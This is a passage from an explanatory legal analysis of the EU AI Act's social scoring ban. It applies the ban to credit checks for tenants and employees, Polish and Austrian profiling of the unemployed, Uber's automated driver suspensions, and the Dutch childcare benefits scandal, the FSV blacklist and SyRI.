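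There is little independent evidence on how well credit scores predict rent arrears. TransUnion claims that its tenant score predicts eviction 15% better than other scores, but this is advertising for its own product. Eviction is also an imperfect measure of arrears because it depends on whether the landlord goes to court. If the claim is right, it is a reason not to reuse an ordinary credit score to screen tenants.

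*Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021), a study of American job seekers, provides some indirect evidence. Among unemployed people who could not meet their essential expenses, 78% had also missed a payment for housing, utilities or the telephone, which suggests that financial trouble in one area tends to spread. But the study also cites surveys in which struggling families often paid the rent first and rotated which other debts they missed. A tenant who paid a credit card late may therefore never have missed the rent.

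Landlords may also read more into records than the records contain. In *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2023), landlords who were shown simulated screening reports applied blanket rules, confused the existence of a record with the outcome of the case, and tended to defer to the scores. Real reports can cause the same confusion because, according to Rona-Tas, many eviction records show that a landlord sued but not who won. If a New York court lets a tenant keep 90% of a disputed rent, the tenant still has a judgment on file for the other 10%.

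Even if renting and borrowing are related, the treatment must be proportionate. Suppose 40 people apply for a flat at €1,000 a month, and an AI-based score puts the best applicant's chance of paying at 98% and another's at 95%. If a tenant who stops paying costs the landlord six months' rent, or €6,000, the weaker applicant adds 3% × €6,000 = €180 to the expected loss. A deposit of three months' rent, the maximum under German law, halves the difference to €90.

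Choosing between applicants on a €90 difference would allow the same small difference to exclude the weaker applicant from one flat after another. The landlord has a serious argument in reply, that 39 applicants will be refused whatever happens and that €90 is a better reason than a coin toss. An authority could still reasonably treat ranking all 40 by a general credit score as disproportionate, though no court has decided the point. A landlord who chooses a tenant first and then checks for unpaid rent or large current debts takes much less legal risk.

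### What happened when US states restricted employer checks

Washington passed the first state law restricting employer credit checks in 2007, according to the Boston Fed's page on *No More Credit Score*. By 2021, eleven states had such limits. All eleven exempt some jobs, commonly in finance and management.

Friedberg and colleagues took 10,249 spells of unemployment from a national survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013, and identified 2,888 in which the job seeker's household had recently failed to meet essential expenses. Because states had introduced bans at different times, the researchers could compare these people's chances of finding work in states with and without a ban, before and after it took effect.

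The bans raised the rate at which financially distressed people found jobs by about 28%. By the study's estimate, this meant finding work roughly seven weeks sooner and earning an extra $3,700. Seven weeks may be slightly too many, because a constant 28% increase in the weekly chance of finding work would shorten a 26-week search by about six weeks. The improvement appeared only after the bans took effect and only among people looking for jobs the bans covered. Newly hired distressed workers also stayed in their jobs longer, which is hard to explain if their credit reports had helped employers avoid bad matches.

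The study found no significant change in overall employment, and could not rule out that other job seekers lost as many jobs as distressed job seekers gained. *No More Credit Score*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, used neighbourhood data instead and found that employment rose among residents of the areas with the lowest average credit scores. Friedberg and colleagues report that the paper also found offsetting losses in areas with slightly higher scores.

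Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on employer credit checks lowered the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary departures among Black new hires by 4 points. They attribute this to employers relying more on other screening tools, such as interviews, which were about 60% less precise for Black applicants than for white ones on their measure of error.

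This finding weakens the claim that credit history is useless for judging a worker. Friedberg and colleagues observed longer employment, but that does not refute the finding, since their survey included few Black job seekers in the states with bans. Credit history may therefore give some information about a job match even if it predicts performance badly. Under the EU test, that would help an employer show a statistical link, but the employer would still need to justify denying someone a job over a late loan payment.

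### A list of purposes or a test of contexts

US federal law regulates reuse mainly by limiting the purposes for which a credit bureau may release a person's report. The main purposes listed in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 are credit, employment, insurance, eligibility for certain government licences or benefits, a court order, the person's own written instructions, and a legitimate business need in a transaction that the person initiated. Landlords rely on the last of these. Employers also need the applicant's written consent.

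The list makes clear in advance who may obtain a report, but nobody on it has to show that credit history is relevant to the decision. Requiring consent does little to protect an applicant who needs the job. Discrimination law has not filled the gap either. Friedberg and colleagues note that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has lost most of its court challenges to credit checks, partly because one court observed that the agency used them for most of its own positions.

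The EU test can prohibit an irrelevant use that lawmakers did not list, and an applicant's consent cannot make a prohibited score lawful. But the test is less predictable and applies only when an AI system has evaluated the person. US employers generally receive a credit report without a score and judge the entries themselves, so the test would not cover this practice.

| Use of credit records | US federal law | The EU's ban |
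|---|---|---|
| A neighbour looks up someone's score out of curiosity | Not allowed | Does not apply, as no worse treatment follows |
| An employer rejects a warehouse worker over an AI-based score | Allowed with written consent | Probably prohibited |
| A manager rejects the same worker after reading a list of debts | Allowed with written consent | Does not apply without an AI-based score |
| A landlord refuses a tenant over an AI-based score | Allowed | Depends on the data and the size of the risk |

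Data protection law still applies to the manager who reads the list of debts. Germany has also moved closer to the American method, because section 37a forbids using a score made under it for another purpose. It is unclear whether renting counts as another purpose, since a bureau could calculate a payment score for both landlords and banks from the start.

### Who is liable

In the US, a credit bureau breaks the law if it supplies a report for a purpose the law does not list, and so does anyone who knowingly obtains a report for such a purpose. In the EU, liability depends on each party's control over the AI system. A bureau that develops and runs its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. If it sells credit scores to an employer knowing that the employer will use them to reject applicants, it takes part in the prohibited practice.

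The bureau has a better defence if the buyer deceived it. The Commission expects providers to rule out prohibited uses in their contracts, take proportionate precautions against foreseeable misuse, and act when they learn of it, but not to monitor everything their customers do. Genicot is right that the maker's intention does not decide whether a use is prohibited, but the bureau's own liability should depend partly on what it knew or could foresee.

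The Commission counts any misuse of an AI system by the buyer as use, even if the provider could not have foreseen it, and a contract clause forbidding the misuse does not protect the buyer. But the buyer must be using the system in the first place, which under the Commission's definition of a deployer means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it operates in practice. An employer who enters applicants' names in a credit bureau's online portal and sets a minimum score plausibly meets that definition, while one who reads a score on a printout the applicant brought hardly does.

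In the printout case, the ban might not apply to anyone, because the bureau produced a lawful score for the applicant and the employer ran no AI system. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case, and the Commission applies the same reasoning to the ban, so a court might well hold the employer responsible here too. Either way, the employer would have to comply with the GDPR.

The Act exempts purely personal use, but the Commission considers an activity professional if it brings someone a regular economic benefit, so even a private landlord with a single flat seems to fall outside the exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, Article 99 of the Act applies the lower figure instead. If a landlord with €12,000 a year in rent counts as such a business,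 the maximum would be €840.

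## Scores for job applicants, workers and unemployed people

Public employment services also score unemployed people to decide who gets training or a subsidised job. The European Commission's list of prohibited practices includes an agency that interviews unemployed people and uses an AI system to score them. The score helps determine whether they get state support for employment. The Commission accepts age and education as relevant but objects to the use of marital status, chronic illness and addiction, which it says have no apparent connection to the purpose of the score. It adds in a footnote that Poland used a similar system until it was found unconstitutional.

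### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres assessed every unemployed person with 24 questions. The software took eight answers, such as age, sex, disability and length of unemployment, from the person's file. A counsellor asked the rest in an interview and ticked answers on a fixed list. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software then recommended one of three profiles. The shares below come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

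| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I, easiest to employ | 2% | Job placement and a few other services, such as a subsidy to start a business |
| II, in between | 65% | The full range, including training and subsidised jobs, if the office had money for it |
| III, hardest to employ | 33% | None of the regular programmes, only special schemes that few offices ran |

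The third of unemployed people with the worst prospects therefore received almost no help. They no longer had to look for work, but they could not appeal against their profile.

The interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or less than 20 seconds per question, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers because it feared that people would lie to get a better profile. One question asked what made it difficult to find work. Its 22 possible answers included health problems and caring for children, but not homelessness or a criminal record, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people who had no address. Another question asked what people were ready to do to find a job. Being willing to work without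 a contract counted in their favour, although Polish labour law requires a written one. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* therefore treats the questionnaire as evidence of how the state expected unemployed people to behave, whether or not it measured their chances of finding a job.

Counsellors could change the recommended profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They had to justify each change in writing, and the software reminded them that it recorded every one. A score that is so rarely changed plays a "sufficiently important role" in the decision, in the Commission's words. Counsellors also influenced the result less visibly, by choosing how to ask a question and which answer to tick.

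The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until an administrative court ordered their release in 2016. Poland's Ombudsman then challenged the law behind the system, which led to the Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). The Tribunal objected on procedural grounds, because Parliament had let a ministerial regulation list the personal data used for profiling instead of listing it in the statute. The judges did not decide whether it was fair to give someone less help because of illness or childcare.

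The government could have kept the system by moving the list into the statute, but it withdrew the system instead. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the withdrawal mainly to the judgment and to an evaluation in the job centres. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of staff in the official evaluation called the profiles useless for their everyday work.

The ban on social scoring might not have stopped the Polish system, even though the Commission cites that system. The software applied a fixed formula to fixed answers. If officials chose the points and thresholds themselves, the system was not AI under the Commission's definition, and only data protection law and the constitution protected the people it scored.

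### Austria's job-chances model

Austria's employment service, the AMS, derived the weights in its model from the records of past jobseekers. The model estimated each person's chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and of at least 180 days in the next two years. It classed people above 66% on the short-term estimate as having good prospects and people below 25% on the long-term estimate as having poor ones. The AMS planned to concentrate its expensive training on everyone in between and to send the group with poor prospects to cheaper counselling.

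The model's developers published one version of the short-term calculation in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds up log-odds as the credit scores described earlier do. A young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling and no other additions or deductions scored 0.10, which corresponds to a 52% chance. The model deducted 0.14 for being a woman, another 0.15 for a woman with care responsibilities, 0.67 for a health impairment and 0.70 for being over 50.

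| Jobseeker, otherwise the same | Log-odds | Short-term chance |
|---|---|---|
| Young man | 0.10 | 52% |
| Young woman with care responsibilities | −0.19 | 45% |
| Young man with a health impairment | −0.57 | 36% |
| Woman over 50 with a health impairment | −1.41 | 20% |

The AMS defended the deductions as a description of the labour market. If employers avoid hiring mothers or older people, an accurate forecast has to be lower for them. This justifies the lower forecast but not the AMS's plan to spend less on people because of it, which would make the effect of employers' discrimination worse.

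Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, a few months before its planned nationwide launch, because it found no sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the prohibition that December. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It applied the SCHUFA reasoning to the AMS, even though a counsellor formally makes the final decision. The lower court therefore had to examine how heavily counsellors would rely on the score in practice.

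The AI Act might not cover a similar model, because it is unsettled whether a regression counts as AI. If it does, the deduction for health is the one most likely to bring the model under the ban on social scoring, given the Commission's labour agency example.

### When illness should count

In the Commission's example, a score that uses health data decides whether someone gets support at all, and an illness can count against them. The Commission's objection to health data is hard to apply to advice about retraining. A bricklayer with a chronic back problem needs different retraining from a healthy one, and a counsellor who ignored the problem would give bad advice.

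Suppose an agency has one training place and two candidates. The training would raise a healthy candidate's chance of finding work from 60% to 65%, and a chronically ill candidate's chance from 20% to 35%. If the agency ranks people by their chance of finding work, the healthy candidate gets the place. If it ranks them by how much the training would help, the ill candidate does. The agency could use the same health records for both rankings. Over a hundred such places, the first ranking would lead to five more people finding work, and the second to fifteen more.

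Ranking by benefit would also exclude the ill candidate if the training raised their chance only from 20% to 22%. The agency could argue that scarce money should go where it does most good, and the candidate could answer that people with the worst prospects have the strongest claim to help. The guidelines do not say which argument should prevail. Preferring some people counts as treating the others worse, so the agency needs a justification whichever way it ranks them.

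Data protection law is stricter, allowing automated decisions to use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Consent is a weak basis here, since people who depend on an agency for their income can hardly refuse. An agency that wants to use health data would do better to rely on a law that specifies their purpose, and to decide first whether a person gets help and then use the data to choose what kind.

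### Ranking job applicants

The AI Act classifies AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk but does not ban it. Until the duties for high-risk systems begin, the main limit is Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of the decisions this article covers.

A company that ranks CVs by qualifications and experience clearly falls outside the ban on social scoring, because applicants supplied the data to get the job and the data concern their ability to do it. Such a ranking can still do harm. In the United States, Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software made by Workday and was rejected every time. He sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2024, on the theory that Workday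 might be acting as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. That order did not decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. If a tool in the EU did discriminate in this way, discrimination law would be the obvious remedy, and the ban on social scoring would matter only if the data or the treatment also met one of its conditions.

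The practice alleged in a second American lawsuit is closer to what the ban covers. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well a candidate matches a job. They allege that Eightfold collects information applicants never submitted, including social media profiles and records of their online activity, and that it must give them the same disclosures a credit bureau would. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide, and does not scrape social media.

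If an employer in the EU used a system like the one alleged, much would depend on where each piece of data came from. People write a profile on a professional network for employers to read, so using it to assess their experience stays within the context of work. An AI-based score that used holiday photos or political opinions, which people post for friends or the public, to reject applicants would probably be prohibited, because it matches the Commission's example of unrelated contexts.

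Behaviour outside work is similar. A haulage company can ask drivers about their driving record, because the job is driving. It would struggle to justify counting a driver's shopping or sports club membership, even if club members turned out to stay in the job longer. The company could lawfully ask all applicants about their previous jobs and how long they stayed in each, which is better evidence of how long they are likely to stay.

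Personality scores are harder to classify. An employer might use an AI system to label someone "unreliable" based on five years of their posts. This would probably meet both the time element and the unrelated-context condition, because the posts span years and come from another part of the person's life. If the system instead reached the same label from a 15-minute video interview for the job, the data would come from the application, and a single interview, like a single language test, would hardly span "a certain period of time". The interview score may therefore fall outside the ban even if it is less accurate than the score based on posts.

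Another prohibition, Article 5(1)(f) of the Act, covers part of this gap. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission applies the ban to recruitment as well. Software may not infer from an applicant's face that they are nervous. It is much less clear whether it may infer that they are an anxious person, because the law distinguishes emotion from personality.

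### How well the scores predict performance

Psychologists have measured for decades how well selection methods predict job performance. They express the result as a correlation, where 0 means a method is no better than chance and 1 means it predicts perfectly. In a 2022 reanalysis of this research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.19 for general questionnaires about conscientiousness, the personality trait that usually predicts performance best. They estimated 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions and interviewers rate the answers on a fixed scale.

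Suppose an employer considers only applicants who score above average, and that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. On these figures, about 56 of every 100 people chosen by the conscientiousness questionnaire would do the job better than the average applicant, compared with about 64 for the structured interview and 50 for random choice. A personality score is therefore a little better than choosing at random. That may be useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but an employer can learn very little from it about any one of them.

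Scores from automated video interviews have less evidence behind them. Louis Hickman and colleagues (2022) trained models to infer personality from recordings of mock interviews. The models worked better when trained on interviewers' impressions than when trained on people's descriptions of themselves. So a video score may largely predict what an observer would think of the applicant, and the observer could be wrong or prejudiced. In 2021 reporters from the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software by the Munich company Retorio, which rated personality from video. Putting on glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf changed a person's scores. HireVue, one of the largest sellers of video interviews, announced the same year that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because the images added too little to its predictions.

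This evidence matters for the ban's second condition because an employer can hardly justify rejecting people on a poor prediction. The employer would have to show that the score measures something the job needs, and that the software measures it equally well in people with and without glasses.

### Evaluating people at work

The Commission allows "specific employee evaluations" but does not define "specific". The word presumably means that the employer is assessing something definite. For example, a call centre might use AI to measure how many customers' problems an employee solves and base a bonus on the result. The data then come from the same work that the bonus rewards.

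An employer moves away from this if it combines many facts into a general rating of the person. Suppose the call centre combines sick days, lunch companions and posts in a staff chat group to predict each employee's "loyalty", and uses the prediction to choose whom to dismiss. The employer could argue that the contexts are related, because staff chat is in one sense workplace data. The dismissal would still be hard to justify, because having lunch with a union representative is not misconduct. Like the municipality's rating of trustworthiness, the loyalty rating also has no specific purpose.

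App-based drivers and couriers depend on scores more than most employees do. Passengers rate the driver after each trip, and a driver whose average is too low can lose access to the app. The ban does not cover such averages on their own, but their consequences can still be unlawful, as the largest case so far on automated decisions about workers shows.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and came to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 if it suspected fraud or if customers' ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently.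 Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

The Dutch regulator found that Uber's driver suspensions were fully automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority CNIL, which worked on the case, stresses the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. It called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). No court has ruled on the appeal yet.

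A human should review a low rating because one complaint can decide whether a new worker is suspended. Suppose a platform suspends drivers whose average falls below 4.5 stars. A new driver with 18 five-star ratings and two one-star ratings has an average of 4.6. If one of the satisfied passengers had given one star instead, the average would be 4.4 and the platform would suspend the driver. The same change would lower the average of a driver with 1,000 ratings by only 0.004. An employee who read the new driver's three complaints might find that one was about traffic, which the driver could not control.

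The fine did not depend on the quality of the ratings or on the use of AI. The GDPR rule concerns who made the decision, while the AI Act's ban depends on what data were used and whether the treatment was justified. If an AI system used ratings and trip records to suspend drivers today, the data and the consequence would both concern driving for the platform, so the ban's first condition would hardly apply. Permanent exclusion over a few bad ratings could still be disproportionate under the second condition. Adding a human reviewer to satisfy the GDPR would not by itself make the platform comply with the ban, because a person can also approve a disproportionate penalty.

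### Limits on data about platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, now regulates these systems directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Instead of asking whether contexts are related, it lists what platforms' automated systems may not do with the data of the people who work through them. Platforms may not:

- process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, or about their private conversations;
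- collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work;
- use data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or taking collective action;
- infer such things as a person's health, ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions or religion.

The list applies from the start of recruitment and covers all automated monitoring and decision-making systems, whether or not they use AI. A platform that tracked a courier's phone in the evening to predict whether they would be late the next morning would break the rule on data from outside work, even if it never acted on the prediction. Under the social scoring ban, an authority would first have to show that an AI system had scored the courier and that the score led, or could lead, to worse treatment.

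The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If these rules had applied in 2018, Uber's automatic suspensions would have broken them, regardless of the reason.

Because a directive works through national law, its protection depends on where a driver works. In a country that has missed the December deadline, drivers cannot normally rely on the directive against a private platform, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Those drivers still have the GDPR and the ban, which apply directly in every member state but take more work to use.

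## The Dutch childcare benefits affair and scores that predict crime

In one of the European Commission's examples, a tax authority's scoring meets both conditions of the ban. The authority uses an AI system to look for child benefit fraud and sorts suspected parents into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". The criteria include low income, dual nationality and social behaviour. Officials inspect the files of parents with high scores, often stop their benefit, demand back what they have received and refuse them the usual repayment arrangements. In a footnote, the Commission compares this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. The actual Dutch score caused less of the damage than the score in the example, which affects how much the ban could have prevented.

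### How parents became suspects

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes and about a third for those on high ones. The benefits office, a division of the tax administration, pays in advance and sets the final amount later, so any mistake becomes a debt. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud. It became stricter still after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

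The Dutch data protection authority reconstructed the scoring in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of applicants for childcare benefit"). From 2013 the benefits office ran a risk model on new applications and on changes to existing ones. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, to compare each application with past correct and incorrect ones, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Caseworkers checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see why the model had picked them. The check could delay payment, and the parent usually had to send in evidence. Because the model learned from past examples, it would probably count as an AI system today.

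One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office's director said that foreign citizenship raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. Foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it treated foreigners who lived there lawfully like those who did not. The office dropped the citizenship indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

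The model never used dual nationality, which the Commission's example mentions, and it counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. The office nevertheless kept unneeded records of second nationalities. In July 2017 the tax administration told the regulator that it had no such data, and the office's director corrected this only in April 2019. Dutch journalists later reported that low income had also raised the score.

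Officials also picked out suspects without the model. A special team looked for organised fraud, mostly by investigating childcare providers. Officials searched the databases by nationality too. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

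### Repaying everything

Selection alone meant some paperwork and a delayed benefit payment for a parent. The ruinous debts came from the rules that officials applied afterwards. The office could reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parent had paid their own share late or incompletely.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the state covers 96%. The family receives €14,400 and should pay €600 itself, but pays only €500. A proportionate correction would reclaim 96% of the missing €100, which is €96. Under the office's approach, the family would have owed the full €14,400. A richer family with the same bill and a subsidy of a third would have owed €5,000 for the same lapse. Poorer parents therefore had larger debts, whether or not their income had raised their score.

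Caseworkers could also mark a parent as a fraudster, however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the tax authorities automatically added the label of deliberate intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, the only purpose of the €3,000 threshold was to process thousands of requests for repayment plans more quickly. A parent with the label could not repay in instalments, so the family in the example had to repay €14,400 at once.

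| Step | What decided it | What happened to the family |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The risk score, or officials searching by nationality or childcare provider | Delayed payment, demands for evidence |
| Repayment | A strict reading of the benefits law | Loss of the whole benefit |
| Intent label | Fixed amounts of money | No repayment in instalments |

The office also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusations were true. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

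### What the inquiries found

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office for its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The data protection authority found three unlawful uses of nationality data and judged two of them discriminatory: the indicator in the model and the use of nationality in fraud investigations. In 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

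The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then compared how each practice affected parents of foreign and Dutch descent, in an account published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In 2014 the odds of being selected by the risk model were 8.4 times as high for parents of foreign descent as for parents of Dutch descent. The odds ratio was 7.0 for the intent label and 16.1 for investigation by the special fraud team.

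These ratios do not adjust for income or family size, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from the nationality indicator. Some of it probably came from other indicators, because the model counted everyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever their descent. The Institute considered the figures strong enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the benefits office had to prove otherwise in individual cases.

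By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, the government put the total at over €1.7 billion.

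The number of real victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary responsible rejected this in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). NRC had relied on records of letters sent to parents, which the state secretary said do not show whether or how a parent answered. The government has refused to reassess everyone, so there may never be a reliable count.

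### How much the score contributed

The model appears to have selected only a minority of the victims. If caseworkers checked 100 high-scoring applications every month from 2013 to 2019, they checked 8,400. Even if each had come from a different parent who then suffered an injustice, that would be about a fifth of the 43,753 recognised victims. Caseworkers may have checked more in some months, since the office said that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8. But most of the other victims probably came to the office's attention in some other way.

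The compensation rules point in the same direction. The state secretary's letter lists five signs that the office treated a parent with bias:

- It stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case.
- It asked for far too many documents.
- It ran a zero-tolerance investigation.
- It did not ask again when information was missing.
- It cut or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

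None of these rules concerns how the office chose the parent. If the office had used an unbiased score or a lottery, the same rules would have ruined other families, though probably fewer immigrants among them.

The score still directed a harsh system towards people who already had less money and less chance of defending themselves. Caseworkers knew only that the computer had flagged an application as suspicious, so they could not tell that citizenship was part of the reason.

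### Applying the two conditions

The Commission's example is simpler than the real case because in the example a single AI system both scores the parents and assigns the intent label. For the first condition, an authority would ask whether the data come from an unrelated context. Income doesn't, since it determines the subsidy rate. Citizenship is borderline because of the residence rule. A Dutch citizen's second nationality has no bearing on a childcare claim, and social behaviour rarely does.

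The inspection itself counts as unfavourable treatment, so using the unrelated data is enough for a breach, even if the caseworker finds nothing wrong and pays the benefit a week late.

The second condition concerns proportionality, and the income data matter here too. Poverty is not misconduct, so it cannot by itself justify treating someone as a suspect. Where a parent did make a mistake, the authority would compare its gravity with the consequence. A debt of €14,400 for an unpaid €100 is clearly disproportionate, and losing the option to repay in instalments makes it worse.

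On the real Dutch facts, the tax administration's one serious defence would have been that the repayment rule, rather than the score, caused the debts. Suppose two families each underpay by €100 and the model picks only the first for a check. That family owes €14,400, but any family the office checked would owe the same. The Commission's example treats the score as the cause, which seems the better reading, because the score decided which of the two families had to pay. Following a strict law would not have helped the office much either, because that law did not ensure proportionate treatment. The highest Dutch administrative court brought proportionality back into these cases in 2019.

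But the office could have complied with the ban without helping any family. If it had dropped the model and chosen files at random, the ban would not have applied and the repayment rule would have stayed in place.

### The fraud blacklist

The tax administration also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Officials could add someone on as little as an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. People on the list did not know they were on it. An entry also raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefits, even if it was based on such a tip.

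DutchNews.nl's *Cash compensation for 13,000 people on tax office blacklist* (2025) reports that the tax office used the blacklist until it became public in 2020. Officials treated Turkish, Moroccan and Eastern European nationality and gifts to mosques as risk factors. The finance ministry has since paid almost 13,000 people between €375 and a little over €1,000 each. More than 300,000 people were on the list, but the ministry maintains that most of them suffered no disadvantage.

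In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) divides the sum among six breaches of the GDPR:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose set in advance | €750,000 |
| Incorrect and outdated entries | €750,000 |
| Poor security | €500,000 |
| Late advice from the internal privacy supervisor | €450,000 |
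| Keeping data far too long | €250,000 |

The ban on social scoring would probably not have covered the list. The label "possible fraudster" counts as a score, but officials assigned it, and a register of their suspicions is not an AI system. The ban could have applied to the childcare model that used the list, because it produced scores from data that included gossip with no proven connection to childcare.

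The gifts to mosques are harder to classify. Taxpayers can deduct gifts to charity, so the data may well come from the tax return and belong to the right context. An inspector may ask for proof that a donor made the gift. But suspecting donors because the recipient is a mosque is unjustified and discriminatory, whoever does it, and it falls under the second condition if an AI system does it.

### The ruling against SyRI

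SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") linked data from different Dutch government bodies, such as tax, benefit, housing and debt records, and reported people whose combined data suggested fraud. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, according to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (Hague District Court, 2020).

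The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but only within limits that protect privacy. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, the court found the government's interests too weak to justify the intrusion and ordered it to stop using SyRI. Part of the problem was that the state had not disclosed the risk model, so outsiders could not check it. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had warned the court of a threat "in particular for the poorest in society". The ruling is final because the government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group.

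The secrecy would also have been a problem under the ban, because nobody outside the government could tell whether SyRI was an AI system. But inspectors could at least have asked the government to explain the model, while the claimants had to litigate for nearly two years without seeing it.

### What the ban would have added

Data protection and human rights law applied to all three Dutch systems without an AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise notes that a later court case about the FSV was decided under administrative and data protection law. The ban would have added to existing law in two ways.

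The ban on social scoring protects people whom discrimination law leaves out. The Dutch data protection authority found the childcare benefits model discriminatory because it used nationality. Low income is not a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law, so a model that used income instead of nationality would have been much harder to challenge on that ground.

Under the ban, the consequences of a score also matter. The fines of €2.75 million and €3.7 million were for collecting and using data, and neither depended on what families had to repay. Under the second condition, a regulator could have objected to the debts themselves, at least for parents the model had selected.

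It would not have helped the Ghanaian parents whom officials found with a database search. It also might not have made the tax administration pay more, because the AI Act lets each member state decide how far its regulators may fine public authorities.

### The ban on predicting crime

Some fraud is a crime, so a fraud score can also come under a second prohibition. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, if the estimate rests solely on a profile of the person or on an assessment of their personality.

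The reason, according to Recital 42 of the Act, is that people should be judged on what they have done, in keeping with the presumption of innocence, and not on behaviour that an AI system predicts from their nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, debts or type of car.

Such predictions mostly flag innocent people when the crime is rare. If one in 1,000 taxpayers commits a serious tax crime, a tool that flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else would flag 80 criminals and 4,995 innocent people among 100,000 taxpayers. Fewer than two in every 100 people flagged would have committed a crime.

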